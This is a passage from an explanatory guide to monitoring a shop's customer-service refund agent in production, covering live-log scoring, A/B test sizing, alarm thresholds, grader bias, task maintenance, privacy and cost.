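| Scoring a sample of live logs | Gradual declines and changes in what customers ask | Mistakes the grader can't recognise |
| Customer complaints | Problems nobody thought to test for | Mistakes that customers like or don't notice |
| Reading logs by hand | Subtle faults and grading errors | Rare faults, because staff can read only a few logs |

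All of these methods depend on knowing which version of the agent produced each result. The shop should record the same version details for live conversations as for test trials, plus the refund policy in force and the model's reasoning setting. The reasoning setting matters because a team that tests an agent with reasoning on and later disables it to save money could expose a fault that its tests had missed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to safety questions barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The study covered only two small models, and only one could reason before answering.

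The scheduled tasks should use the same servers, instructions and tools as customers' requests, but with test accounts so that no real money moves. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two sets of results from an unchanged model to show how large a difference chance can produce. He also recommends that a report of "no change" include how large a change the test could have missed. Before changing both the model and the instructions, the shop should test each change alone, because *AI Assurance* describes changing both at once as the riskiest kind of update.

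Suppose the shop has grown and its agent now handles 4,000 conversations a day. The shop releases a new version gradually, starting with 5% of customers, who have about 200 conversations a day. If the new version fails in half of these, staff will find out within hours. But if its success rate is 89% instead of the old version's 92%, it will cause only about six extra failures a day, and staff probably won't notice.

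Measuring such a small difference requires a live comparison (an A/B test), in which the shop randomly assigns customers to the old or new version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 89%, the shop would need to score about 1,500 conversations with each version. That takes more than a week if 5% of customers get the new version and less than a day if half do. Even then, the shop should run the test for a full week, since weekend customers may ask for different things. It should also keep each customer on the same version, including when they return with a follow-up question.

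### Scoring without an answer key

Each test task has an expected final state, but a live conversation doesn't. Anthropic lists this lack of a reference answer as a weakness of production monitoring. The shop can still assemble evidence from several sources:

- **Hard rules.** Code can check every conversation for refunds that exceed the price paid or come before the postcode check. This costs almost nothing, but it can't detect a refund that the agent wrongly refused.
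- **Recalculation.** Where the customer's reason is not in dispute, code can work out the correct refund from the order record and the policy.
- **An LLM judge.** A judge can read the log and decide whether the agent followed the policy and told the customer the right amounts. It can't know whether the kettle was really cracked.
- **Later events.** The shop can check whether the customer wrote again about the same order, disputed the payment or got a different decision from staff. These signals arrive late, and a customer who gives up leaves no trace.
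- **Staff review.** Support workers with access to the order system can grade a small random sample. Their verdicts also show how often the judge is wrong.

Staff must calculate the success rate from a random sample of conversations. They should also read conversations that ended in a complaint or took unusually long, but adding these to the random sample would make the agent look worse than it is.

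The shop should also calculate a separate rate for each type of request. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan found that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, even though two of them had clearly shifted. An average over all refunds could similarly hide a fault that affects only voucher payments.

### When to raise an alarm

Suppose the shop scores 400 random conversations a day, and the agent has succeeded in 92% of them over several stable months. If conversations are independent and the grader is accurate, the standard error of one day's score is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), or 1.36 percentage points. The shop sets an alarm for any score more than three standard errors below the 92% baseline, or below 87.9%. If the agent hasn't changed, this will produce a false alarm about once in 500 days.

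If the agent's true success rate falls to 89%, most daily scores will still be above 87.9%, so the alarm will sound on only about one day in four. The chance that it won't sound for a whole week is roughly one in seven. If the shop pools a week's 2,800 conversations, the standard error shrinks to 0.51 points and the alarm level rises to 90.5%. The alarm will then detect the drop about 99% of the time.

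| True success rate | Alarm from one day's data | Alarm from one week's data |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (no change) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 91% | 2% | 16% |
| 89% | 24% | 99% |
| 85% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The shop should use both alarms, because a daily check catches a serious fault quickly and a weekly one catches smaller declines. It could also update the seven-day total every morning instead of weekly. After a fall to 89%, that total would be below the alarm level about 60% of the time on the fourth day and 85% on the fifth. However, the extra checks would produce more false alarms.

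Neither alarm would reliably catch a fault like Anthropic's routing error in its early stage. If such a fault made 0.8% of conversations fail, the weekly alarm would sound in only about one week in 15.

The assumption of independence is often wrong. Pan and colleagues warn that events in field records tend to depend on one another and vary more than simple formulas predict. For example, a delivery company's bad day may bring the shop many difficult complaints at once. If such causes made the agent's underlying success rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the daily alarm would sound falsely about once every six or seven weeks. The shop can avoid this by basing the alarm on how much its daily scores have varied in the past, but the alarm would then be less sensitive, catching the fall to 89% on about 8% of days and in 81% of weeks.

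An inaccurate grader also makes the alarm less sensitive. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison before and after a change, as long as they stay the same. This works for a constant bias, but a judge that often misses failures will make the change look smaller. The judge described earlier, which passed 95% of good trials and 30% of bad ones, would report a fall from 89.8% to 87.9% when the true fall was from 92% to 89%. Even with independent conversations, an alarm set three standard errors below that judge's baseline would sound on about 6% of days and in 65% of weeks after the fall.

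When an alarm sounds, the shop can narrow down the cause with a few comparisons:

1. Have the judge score a stored batch of old logs again. If their scores have fallen too, the judge has changed.
2. Compare success rates within each type of request. If these are steady but the average has fallen, customers are asking for different things.
3. Rerun the fixed tasks. If their scores have fallen, the model, the scaffold or a shared tool has probably changed.
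4. If the fixed tasks still pass, look for differences between test and live conditions, such as a slow payment service or a kind of request that no task includes.

### Keeping the tasks up to date

Each confirmed live failure can become a new task. The developer recreates the order record as it was at the start of the conversation, replaces the customer's personal details and writes down the correct outcome. The developer then runs several trials on the version that failed to check whether the task reproduces the problem.

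Whoever changes the shop's policy should update the affected tasks at the same time. If the shop shortens its return period to 14 days, an agent that correctly follows the new policy will fail any old task whose expected outcome is a refund on day 20.

Other tasks become too easy to measure progress. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-step coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Public benchmarks can also become too easy. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that developers were moving from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, because the best models were approaching the older benchmark's ceiling. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced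 SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices.

New tasks make scores harder to compare over time. If the shop replaces ten easy tasks with ten hard ones, the agent's average score will fall even if the agent hasn't changed. The shop should keep a core set of tasks unchanged, report the score on that set separately, and run the current agent on both the old and new suites whenever it makes a large change to the suite.

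Someone needs to be responsible for this work. Anthropic found it worked best for a dedicated team to maintain the testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. In the shop, one engineer could maintain the suite, and support workers could propose tasks, since they hear about new problems first.

### Privacy and cost

Live logs contain names, addresses and sometimes details that customers didn't need to share. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. The company said it would develop tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy.

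The shop should remove personal details from logs before sending them to a judge hosted by another company, but deleting those details can make grading impossible. Without postcodes, for instance, the judge can't tell whether the customer gave the right one. The shop can instead give each real postcode its own invented replacement and use it throughout the log, so the judge can still tell whether two postcodes match. It should also limit who can read the original logs, delete those logs after a set period and keep only the scores for long-term comparison.

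Continuous evaluation is a recurring expense that some projects have underestimated. Chauvin and colleagues mention one that ran a set of benchmarks daily on five hosted models and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. At the grading price quoted earlier, scoring 400 conversations a day would cost the shop about $32, compared with $316 for all 4,000. The nightly regression tasks would add the cost of running the agent through 125 test conversations. Reading 50 logs a week at ten minutes each would take staff just over eight hours.

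Scoring every conversation instead of 400 would reduce the daily standard error from 1.36 points to 0.43, but it wouldn't correct a judge that misses the same faults every time. Once the weekly alarm is sensitive enough, the shop would do better to spend extra money on staff reviews and new tasks.
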